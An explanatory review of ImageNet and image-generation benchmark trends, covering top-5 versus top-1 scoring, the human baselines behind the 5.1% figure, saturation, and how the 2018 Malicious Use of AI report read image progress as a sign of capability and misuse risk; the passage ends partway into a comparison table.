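# Benchmark Trends in Image Recognition and Generated Media as Indicators of AI Capability and Misuse Risk

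## Benchmarks, human baselines and the 2018 argument from image progress to risk

Image benchmarks are fixed sets of picture tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare computer systems over time. In the best known, ImageNet, a system names the object in a photograph, and researchers have used its scores since 2010 to track how well machines recognise things. From 2014, newer systems began to make convincing pictures instead of labelling them. Researchers have tracked that progress too, but they agree much less on how to measure it. People have used both records to claim that AI has passed human level, to forecast what it will do next, and to warn of misuse such as deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, video or audio that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

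In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) present progress in image recognition alongside progress in image generation. The report came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors were from universities, the AI company OpenAI and campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). One figure shows accuracy on ImageNet. They write that over the previous half-decade the best systems had improved from categorising around 70% of images correctly to 98%, better than a human benchmark of 95%. The other figure shows four faces from papers published between 2014 and 2017, all made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. They found the faces even more striking, because such images had been crude a few years earlier and were now "nearly indistinguishable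 from photographs".

The ImageNet graph comes from Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), an online notebook of benchmark results. EFF launched it to find out, among other things, the "ratio of hype to real progress" in the field. Peter Eckersley also co-wrote the 2018 report. In the notebook's ImageNet series, the error rate falls from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, with most of the drop after 2011.

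The row of faces has no accompanying score, so readers have to judge the realism by eye, and the four pictures did not come from a common test. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained on the Toronto Face Database and printed random draws, "not cherry-picked". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used about 350,000 face crops from the web. Liu and Tuzel (2016), in *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked with crops of 128 by 128 pixels and had a different aim, which was to produce matching pairs of faces, for instance with and without glasses. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, built a new set of 30,000 high-quality photographs to generate faces of 1,024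 by 1,024 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as Liu and Tuzel's crops. The examples in the body of their paper were selected rather than drawn at random.

So some of the improvement in the row comes from better training data, and some may come from better selection of images, but much of it is real. Karras and colleagues were more cautious about the faces they generated than the 2018 report was. They wrote that "there is a long way to true photorealism" and complained that their generator bent objects that should be straight, but thought that convincing realism "may now be within reach", especially for this one set of faces.

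### From the two figures to a forecast

Brundage and colleagues link these trends to risk in two ways. Some of the abilities are already useful to an attacker. Face recognition can help aim an autonomous weapon, and generated images can help someone impersonate another person online or sway public opinion. They also treat the results as "early indicators of the potential of AI".

1. Scores rose fast on image tasks, and also on games, speech recognition and a few other tasks.
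2. On some of these tasks machines passed people, and for many others nothing in principle makes human performance the upper limit.
3. The techniques behind the gains had received serious attention for only about a decade, and they are often general-purpose.
4. So it "will not be surprising" if AI systems soon become competent at a wider variety of security-relevant tasks.

The guarded conclusion includes no probability and no date beyond "soon", although the report as a whole covers only technology that existed in early 2018 or seemed plausible within five years. Its specific predictions of misuse, from tailored phishing to fabricated video of state leaders, also depend on assumptions about how cheap AI systems are to run and how easily they spread.

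The argument's step about surpassing human performance matters more than it may seem to. A machine that only matches people makes existing attacks cheaper and more frequent, while one that surpasses them makes new attacks feasible. The paper's example is voice imitation, since most people cannot mimic someone else's voice realistically.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* then qualifies much of its own argument. It warns against assuming fast progress on any given task, and notes that much of robotics had changed far less over the same decade. Its most damaging caveat is that researchers often choose the tasks they study most because those tasks are tractable. A note in the margin says a task is more promising if it has a perfect simulation, quick signals of progress, plenty of data on people doing it well, or a solution that needs no common sense. ImageNet offers a numerical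 score and more than a million labelled photographs. It was close to an ideal task for the methods that did well on it, so rapid progress on it is weak evidence about tasks that lack those advantages.

This caveat does not affect the point about direct use, because software that generates convincing faces can be used even if robotics lags behind. But that point depends on evidence that the faces do convince people, and a row of four pictures cannot provide it.

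The early-indicator argument is weaker. It depends on the claim that the techniques are general, and neither figure is much evidence for that, since the graph follows a single task and the faces come from a single family of generators applied to a single subject. Karras and colleagues also tried their method on 30 categories of scenes and objects, with better results on some than others. The 2018 report also cites games and speech recognition, but those are popular tasks too, so the same selection applies to them. Tasks chosen for their bearing on security, before anyone knew whether the methods would work, would provide better evidence. Little such evidence existed in 2018, and the authors concede that nobody had comprehensively tracked trends across domains or had much theory to explain them.

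### What goes into a benchmark score

Eckersley and Nasser's notebook separates problems, metrics and measurements, which helps to keep such claims apart. A *problem* is an ability, such as recognising what is in an image. A *metric*, which is what most people mean by a benchmark, is one way of measuring progress on the problem, usually with a particular dataset. A *measurement* is the score of one system at one time. A trend line connects measurements on a metric, but the claims people draw from it are nearly always about the problem or something wider.

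ImageNet has a *training set* of about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Developers adjust their system until its answers match these labels. They then score it on a *test set* of photographs not used in training, because a system could otherwise get full marks by memorising. Both sets come from the same collection, so a high score shows that a system can handle new pictures of the same kind, but not that it can handle *distribution shift*, a difference between the images it learned from and the ones it is given later.

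The scoring rule matters as much as the pictures. In the 2018 graph, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the system's five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* identifies the 28.2% of 2010 as an error rate under this rule, known as *top-5 error*. A stricter measure, *top-1 accuracy*, allows only one guess. Shankar and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the best models were still just short of 90% on this measure in 2020. Comparing that figure with the 98% of 2017, without accounting for the different rules, would wrongly suggest that machines had got worse.

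Shankar and colleagues also remark on how odd it is to reduce visual comprehension to a single number. The score treats ImageNet's labels as correct, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* documents systematic labelling problems that often stem from how the dataset was collected. The AI Index (2019), a yearly survey of the field, offers a more modest reading of the trend, calling ImageNet accuracy a proxy for wider progress in image recognition by systems that learn from labelled examples. Even that reading infers more than the benchmark measures, and the 2018 argument depends on several further inferences.

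### Human baselines and saturation

A *human baseline* is the score that people get on a benchmark under stated conditions. Without one, a graph of accuracy can't show when a system passes human level. Reports of the baseline often omit the conditions. The 95% figure for ImageNet comes from the better of two expert annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts points out that nobody knows what highly trained people would score, since people don't practise sorting ImageNet pictures.

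*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, says that developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also report any important differences between the human and machine tests. The same recommendations apply to baselines for recognizing photographs, but the passage of the 2018 report that cites the 95% mark includes none of this information.

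Even with full reporting, someone has to decide which people to use as the human baseline. Eckersley and Nasser use separate tags for problems that capable people can solve, problems that only the very best people or organisations can solve, and problems that nobody can solve yet. They call performance relative to humans "a very arbitrary standard" but keep it because it is familiar.

A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates the best systems. This threshold is easy to confuse with human-level performance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a saturation index S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. To stop very large test sets from dominating, they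 calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n.

If the best system scores 98% on a benchmark of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 97%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 percentage points, so R is 0.45 and S is 0.81, in their "high" band. If the fifth-best system scored 90% instead, S would drop to about 0.003. The index measures only how close the leading scores are to each other, so the authors add a second condition, that the scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. Leading scores that are close together but well below the ceiling show stagnation, which a new method may end.

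This definition does not refer to human performance. Systems can pass the human baseline on a benchmark that still distinguishes between them, or get similar scores far below that baseline. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 text benchmarks were saturated, and they name ImageNet as a test on which most new models score near the ceiling. Once scores reach that point, the trend line flattens whether or not the systems are still improving.

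### Recognising an image and generating one

Researchers can mark a recognition system's label for an image right or wrong, but they have no answer key for a generated photograph of a person who does not exist. Karras and colleagues wrote that comparing generators by looking through large numbers of images is "tedious, difficult, and subjective", and they instead computed statistical distances between small patches of real and generated images. Other researchers ask people to choose between pairs of images or to say which ones are real.

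A *GAN* consists of a generator, which turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is a real one from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to counterfeiters and police who force each other to improve. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses that the generator never sees real images directly and learns only through the discriminator. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half.

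A *diffusion model* learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Radford and colleagues mentioned the idea in a single sentence in 2015, and the 2018 row of faces includes no image made this way. Diffusion later became the basis of many *text-to-image models*, which make an image from a written description, called the prompt.

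A *multimodal model* takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can ask what is happening in a picture instead of getting only one of 1,000 labels. Eckersley and Nasser already listed questions about images as a separate problem in 2017, reasoning that comprehending an image also means recognising events, relationships and context.

The word "indistinguishable" has two meanings here. In GAN theory, it means that an ideal discriminator network cannot tell generated images from real ones, while in the 2018 report it means that people cannot. Only an experiment on people can establish whether they can tell the images apart.

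How far image trends can serve as evidence of capability or danger depends on three questions. What does each score measure, given its scoring rule and choice of images? Which people set the "human level", how many were there, and under what conditions were they tested? Does the trend predict anything outside the benchmark, whether what AI systems will be able to do or what harm people will do with them? The last question may well need separate answers for capability and harm. Generators could improve every year while fraudsters keep using cheaper methods. Fraud with generated faces could also spread in a year when no benchmark score changes, because the tools had become free.

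## ImageNet accuracy from 2010 to today

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and the line in the 2018 graph shows the winners' scores. Researchers still use the same photographs, but with a stricter scoring rule and far more outside training data, so later scores aren't directly comparable with those in the graph.

### How the organisers built the test

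The pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs under nearly 22,000 headings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the headings come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms. The researchers queried several image search engines for each heading. To get a larger and more varied pool, they also searched with broader words added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

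They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture contained the object. At least ten workers voted on every image in a first sample, and the researchers used those votes to estimate how much agreement each category needed. Pictures of Burmese cats, for example, needed more votes than pictures of cats in general. The organisers later checked 1,500 of the challenge's test images themselves and found five wrong labels. But the workers only had to confirm that the object was somewhere in the picture, and researchers who later looked for other kinds of faults found many more.

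The challenge uses 1,000 of the headings as its classes. No class includes another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog". The organisers changed 321 classes in 2011, dropping some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. The classes and images then stayed fixed, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Teams ran their systems on the test images and sent the answers to a server for marking.

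Each image has only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. This is why the organisers allowed five guesses. Their example is a photograph of a strawberry and an apple with the label "strawberry". Suppose a system's guesses, in order of confidence, are apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and bowl. Top-1 accuracy counts this as a mistake, while top-5 error counts it as correct. Over N test images,

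top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't.

Top-5 error doesn't penalise a system for naming another object in the image first, such as an apple, but it also helps a system that can't tell five terrier breeds apart and lists them all. The organisers initially also used top-1 error and a measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

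### The winning scores

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the winning error for every year. The table gives the same series, with more exact figures that the organisers and teams published.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | 2.4 points (9% of errors) |
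| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% | 9.4 points (36%) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 points (29%) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 points (43%) |
| 2015 | Residual network | 3.57% | 3.1 points (46%) |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 points (16%) |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 0.7 points (25%) |

The first two winners relied on features that people had designed, such as descriptions of local edge patterns, and trained a separate classifier on them. AlexNet, which a University of Toronto team entered under the name SuperVision, learned its features directly from the pixels. It was a large *convolutional neural network* with 60 million adjustable parameters. This type of network applies the same small filters across the whole image. The team trained it on graphics processors and used *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any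 of them. The runner-up that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

The 2015 winner addressed a different problem, that networks became harder to train as they got deeper. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had each block of layers learn only a correction, or residual, to add to its input. A block can then leave its input almost unchanged when no correction is useful. With this design they trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as the VGG networks that came second in 2014. Their entry was also the first winner with a lower error than the human annotator's 5.1%.

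These scores are teams' best efforts, and a single network does considerably worse. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the last winner as a small group of networks. The team ran them on several sizes and crops of each picture and combined their answers. One of those networks, using a single crop, had a top-5 error of 4.47% on the validation images, about twice the winning figure.

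By then the test was also getting worse at separating the leading teams. AlexNet beat its nearest rival by almost 10,000 of the 100,000 test images. In ImageNet's 2016 results, first and second place were 40 images apart.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between classes. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014. Even on this generous measure, accuracy ranged from 100% on 121 classes to as low as 59% among the hardest classes, which included hooks, water bottles and restaurants.

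### Was AlexNet a break in the trend?

People often describe AlexNet as a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tests this by calculating how many years of progress at the earlier rate would match AlexNet's improvement. The earlier trend consists of only two winning scores, from 2010 and 2011, so a straight line fits it perfectly on any scale, and AI Impacts therefore tried three scales.

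The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, or about 3.9 years of progress at that rate, but came only one year later, so it was about three years early. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the error rate makes AlexNet four years early, and using the reciprocal makes it six. AI Impacts finds these two measures more plausible than the raw error rate, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving a 2% error. All three estimates are below this analysis's ten-year threshold for a major discontinuity, so AlexNet does not qualify as one.

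The exact numbers are not very reliable. The answer based on raw error would have been more than six years if the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, and about a year and a half if it had scored one point better. The organisers replaced almost a third of the classes between those two contests, which could easily have shifted the score by a point.

Winners from 2013 to 2015 removed an average of 40% of the remaining errors each year, slightly more than AlexNet had and well above the old pace of 9% a year. That looks like a lasting change of pace, at least for a few years, rather than an isolated jump. Some of it probably came from extra effort, since Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012 and 157 in 2015.

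### How the choice of axis changes the story

The rise from around 70% to 98% accuracy in the 2018 report can look modest or large depending on the measure. Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, and the error rate fell fifteenfold, from 30% to 2%. A third measure is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the accuracy. It rises from 0.85 at 70% accuracy (a ratio of 7 to 3) to 3.89 at 98% (49 to 1).

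A rise from 50% to 78% is the same number of points but looks very different on the other two axes.

| Axis | 70% to 98% | 50% to 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +28 points | +28 points |
| Error rate | 15 times lower | 2.3 times lower |
| Log-odds | 0.85 to 3.89 | 0 to 1.27 |

Which year of the challenge looks most important also depends on the scale. In percentage points of accuracy, 2012, the year of AlexNet, had by far the largest gain. In log-odds, 2015 had the largest gain at 0.66, followed by 2014 at 0.62 and 2012 at 0.57. The log-odds gain in 2017 was more than twice the gain in 2011, although progress seems to have nearly stopped by 2017 when measured in percentage points.

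The best axis depends on the purpose. Someone who corrects a system's mistakes by hand will care that there are one-fifteenth as many. Log-odds have no ceiling, so they are convenient for extending a trend, but they stretch the top of the scale so much that going from 98% to 99% counts the same as going from 50% to 67%. Near the top, a few wrong labels can also shift the line a lot. A forecaster who picks the axis after seeing which one gives the straightest or steepest line is adding an assumption that the data can't support.

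### After the challenge

The organisers announced the end of the competitions in ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017). Nine days after the final results, they passed the hosting to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests (ImageNet, 2017). Researchers now usually report scores on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels they can see. This is a weaker check than a test with hidden labels, because developers can try many versions of a system against the same answers.

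The scoring rule also changed, from top-5 to top-1 accuracy. In a review of the leading methods, Byerly and co-authors note that the best-known online ranking used top-1 accuracy. Top-5 scores had little room to improve. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a community list of published results, includes a top-5 score of 99.02% from 2021.

The challenge-era networks look less impressive when measured by top-1 accuracy. The versions in *MAPS* (2026), taken from a standard software library, score 56.5% for AlexNet, 71.6% for VGG-16 and 76.1% for a 50-layer residual network. The single network from the 2017 winners reached 81.3%. In OpenCodePapers' list, the best score was 88.4% by November 2019 and 91.0% by May 2022.

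Much of the later gain came from *pretraining*, in which developers first train a network on a much larger collection of images, often from the web, and then adjust it to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AlexNet's team tried something similar in 2012, when adding more of ImageNet's own pictures cut their error from 16.4% to 15.3%. OpenCodePapers lists a network called MaxViT-L at 86.4% with the standard training set, 88.3% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, and 89.1% after pretraining on JFT, a much bigger private Google collection. The network design and image resolution are the same each time, so the extra 2.7 points reflect the data and the additional training.

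The best published score still seems to be the 91.0% that CoCa reached in May 2022. CoCa is a Google model with 2.1 billion parameters, trained on images and text and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It ranks first on both OpenCodePapers and CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a leaderboard updated in May 2026. Neither leaderboard is official. CodeSOTA omits the 90.98% result that OpenCodePapers ranks second, about 10 images behind CoCa, so a higher score could be missing from both.

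Researchers still use ImageNet to compare network designs, often at scores well below the record. *Deformba* (2026) reports 85.4% for its base model. The smallest version of *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) gets 81.3%, level with the single network from the 2017 winners. Its developers present that as a good result for a small model, and they compare designs partly by size and the computation they need. Progress can therefore continue while the record stays flat, because the computing power needed for a given accuracy can keep falling.

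### General multimodal models on the same images

Multimodal models have scored lower on ImageNet than systems built for image recognition. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), from the Swiss university EPFL, evaluates GPT-4o, o4-mini and models from the Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama families. None came close to the best specialist systems on any of the standard vision tasks, which included naming objects in ImageNet photographs.

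*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for 31,250 validation images from 625 of the classes. With the original labels, GPT-4o scored 76.4% and Qwen3-VL, the best of the open models, scored 68.7%. EVA-02, a specialist network trained on ImageNet, scored 90.1%. SigLIP 2, which matches images to text and had no special training on ImageNet's labels, scored 84.1%.

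Part of the gap arises because a multimodal model writes its answer freely and may use a name that isn't on ImageNet's list of classes. For one photograph labeled "breakwater", GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave an answer outside the list for 27% of images. Matching such answers to the nearest class name raised its score from 43.4% to 52.7%.

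The number of options matters even more. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing between the right label and three random ones, 90.7% when the three wrong labels were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 classes. Depending on which score they cite, someone could claim that the model has near-perfect recognition or a clear deficit. Correcting the labels also narrows the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from about 14 points to 8.

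The figures in both studies describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well have closed some of the gap. Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because technical problems with access made it hard to evaluate reliably.

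## How the human score on ImageNet was measured

The human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 photographs in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the figure in their paper on the ImageNet challenge, call this person A1. A1 was almost certainly Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that organised the challenge. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) describes how he set out to measure human accuracy, and he mentions on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

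After GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.7%, Andrej Karpathy thought the figure would only be meaningful when compared with a human error rate. A few years earlier, he had run a quicker test of the same kind on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. His accuracy was 94%, compared with 77% for the best system at the time. By 2014, the best networks had reached about 92%.

Karpathy explains that people make mistakes on labels other people supplied because the test is harder than the labeling was. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures only had to confirm a suggested label, such as Border Terrier, while someone taking the test has to pick the right label from 1,000 options, many of them other terriers.

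### Two annotators and a web page

Karpathy wrote a web page that showed annotators one photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes. The list grouped similar classes, such as motor vehicles, and showed a row of 13 example pictures from the training set for each class. Annotators could scroll through the list or search it by name, and then clicked on five classes. This took about a minute per image on average, or roughly 25 hours for 1,500 images. They recognised some objects at once but needed several minutes for some dogs, birds and monkeys.

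Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which classes were on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. The table shows the annotators' practice and the results the researchers report for each of them and for GoogLeNet on the same images.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
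| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

A1 made 76 errors, and a different random sample of 1,500 images would have given a slightly different number. For an error rate p measured on n images, the usual 95% interval is

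p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.051 and n = 1,500, the margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The 2015 winner's 3.57% is below that range, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the machine's lead over A1.

But the interval covers only variation between images, not differences between people. The same formula gives A2 a range of about 8% to 16%, which doesn't overlap with A1's. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, A1 made 11 errors and A2 made 24, so A2 didn't do worse just because of harder images. A2's shorter practice is the obvious explanation, but two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of ability.

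Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that A1 was better than GoogLeNet, with a one-sided p-value of 0.022. Their test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images. A paired test is more sensitive here because it uses only the 118 images that only one of the two classified correctly. A1 got 72 of these right and GoogLeNet got 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in A1's favour would happen only about 1% of the time.

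The annotators also tended to miss different images. For all but five of the 204 shared images, at least one annotator was right, which gives an error of about 2.4%, compared with GoogLeNet's 4.9%. This suggests that a group of people could do better than A1 alone, although the comparison favors the humans because two annotators have up to ten guesses between them.

### What A1 got wrong

The researchers went through the mistakes by hand and sorted most of them by cause.

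| Cause | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar animals or breeds apart | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

The few wrong labels in the sample cost both of them roughly equally.

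Two thirds of A1's errors, the 50 in the first three rows, come from limited knowledge of ImageNet's categories and have little to do with eyesight or understanding a scene. Without them, A1's error would have been 1.7%. Practice could not remove all of them, but Russakovsky and colleagues expected that specialists in animal breeds would avoid many in the first group and that more practice would reduce the second. GoogLeNet's error rate was close to A1's but reflected quite different abilities, since its errors included things that people find easy, such as sunglasses on a standing person or an ant on a stem.

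### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts uses A1's score as the trained human level in its estimate of how long machines took to go from beginner to expert level. To estimate the untrained level, AI Impacts researchers and a few friends took the test on Karpathy's web page. The five people got between 74% and 89% of images right, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and because they had no time limit, their scores partly depend on their patience.

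From these two levels AI Impacts derives three periods:

- over 14 years to reach an untrained person, from LeNet, an early image-recognition network of 1998, to AlexNet in 2012
- 3 years to get from there to a trained person, in 2015
- 5 more years of progress beyond that, up to 2020

Only the middle period runs from one human score to another. The first begins 11 years before ImageNet existed, and the last ends in 2020 because AI Impacts made the estimate that year.

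The three-year figure also depends on which of the five untrained people sets the untrained level. If it is the best of them, with an error of 11%, the first winner to pass that level was GoogLeNet in 2014. If it is the worst, at 26%, the 2011 winner had already narrowly passed it. Machines therefore took anywhere from one to four years to get from the untrained level to A1's. The trained and untrained levels may even overlap, since A2, who had practised, did slightly worse than the best of the untrained five.

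For the upper crossing, AI Impacts cites a single network from 2015 with an error of about 4.5%, but that is within A1's sampling interval. The winning entry from the same year is better evidence. Both comparisons depend on A1 being representative of trained people, which a later experiment with more people gives reason to doubt.

### Five labellers with better training

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google Brain, describes a year-long experiment with five people. The paper also changed the scoring rule, because top-1 accuracy can mark a sensible answer wrong and top-5 accuracy can reward listing every similar class.

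The researchers used *multi-label accuracy* instead. Each person or model gives one answer, which counts as correct if it matches any label that reviewers accepted for the image. For example, an African elephant with tusks can also be labeled "tusker". For the typical model in the study, this score was 8.9 points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy, so the results are not directly comparable with A1's.

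All five labellers were authors of the paper. Shankar and colleagues say they wanted more labellers, but found it hard to motivate outsiders to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. Labellers A, B and C had reviewed labels for the test images, so they did not look at the data for six months before training. Labellers D and E had never seen those images.

The labellers trained for about two months, focusing on the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. They practised on groups they found difficult, including terriers, monkeys and stingrays, and got immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart and took advice from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class, whereas A1 had 13 per class.

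Each person then labelled 2,000 images over four weeks, which took a median of 36 hours. Half the images came from ImageNet's original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. The table shows multi-label accuracy in percent for the five people, an older standard network (ResNet-50) and the best model in the study (FixRes), which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images.

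| | Original, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | Original, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

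Even after the same long training, the five people's error rates on the original images ranged from 2.7% to 8.1%, a threefold difference that makes any single "trained human" score look doubtful. Three of the five beat FixRes on these images by small margins. E's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

All five people beat the best model on the newer photographs. Their scores changed by less than a point between the two sets, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points. All five also scored 3 to 9 points higher than the best systems of early 2015. The first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet appeared at that time, about five years too early by this measure.

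The labellers were much more accurate on objects than on animals and other organisms. Of ImageNet's classes, 590 are objects and 410 are organisms, including 118 dog breeds by the researchers' count. On objects alone, the labellers' average accuracy rose by more than 3 points, while that of FixRes fell by half a point. The best person was then 4.1 points ahead of FixRes on the original images and 10.7 points ahead on the new ones. All five people mislabelled the same ten images, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 models in the study mislabelled the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects. A test with fewer dog breeds would have had a noticeably higher human baseline, and nobody chose the number of breeds with human performance in mind.

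A weakness of the study is that the five labellers helped grade their own answers. The researchers had at first judged only labels that models proposed, so after the test the labellers had to decide which human answers were also acceptable. To limit bias, they mixed in model predictions and did not look back at their own answers. Any remaining bias seems unlikely to explain the gap on objects, where the correct answer is usually clearer.

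Shankar and colleagues also warn against treating their scores as the limit of human performance, since labellers might do better with longer training. Models' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet has risen since 2020, so the best current systems may well beat labeller E on the original photographs.

### Measuring difficulty by viewing time

An average score also doesn't show how difficult the images are. The labellers took a median of a minute or less on about three quarters of the images, and among these, they scored between 97.6% and 99.5% on the ones from the original set. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used this kind of difference to measure difficulty without relying on any model.

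The MIT-led team defined an image's *minimum viewing time* as the shortest time it must be on screen for most people to recognise the object in it. They took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their homes, and cropped each image around the object. A participant saw the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a patterned image that interrupts further visual processing. The participant then had unlimited time to choose from 50 object names, so random guesses would be right 2% of the time.

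Seven people saw each image at each duration. If three of them recognised the chair in an image at 50 milliseconds, five at 100 milliseconds and more at every longer duration, the image's minimum viewing time would be 100 milliseconds. The study had 2,647 online workers, and after removing faulty images the team had about 200,000 answers for 4,771 images.

Most of the images were easy. Mayo and colleagues estimate nearly 90% of a model's score on these datasets comes from images people recognise quickly. Models do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even though the two datasets had almost the same mix of difficulty. Most models' accuracy fell sharply on the images people needed longer to recognise. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 images, human accuracy barely fell, and with 10 seconds of viewing it was close to 100%.

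Most model families also improved mainly on easy images as they grew larger. The exception was CLIP, a family trained to match images with text, which improved on hard images too. The average score can therefore rise even when progress on hard images is slow.

The near-perfect human result needs as much context as A1's 5.1%. Participants chose between 50 familiar household objects that the researchers had picked to be dissimilar, so they never had to tell apart similar classes such as terrier breeds. Cropping had also removed most of the clutter from the images. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how difficulty affects people and models than about which would score higher on ImageNet as a whole.

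### How the 5.1% figure compares with newer standards

Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who use a human baseline to report who took part, the test conditions and the resources participants could use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and tools, and testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

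| Item | The ImageNet figure |
|---|---|
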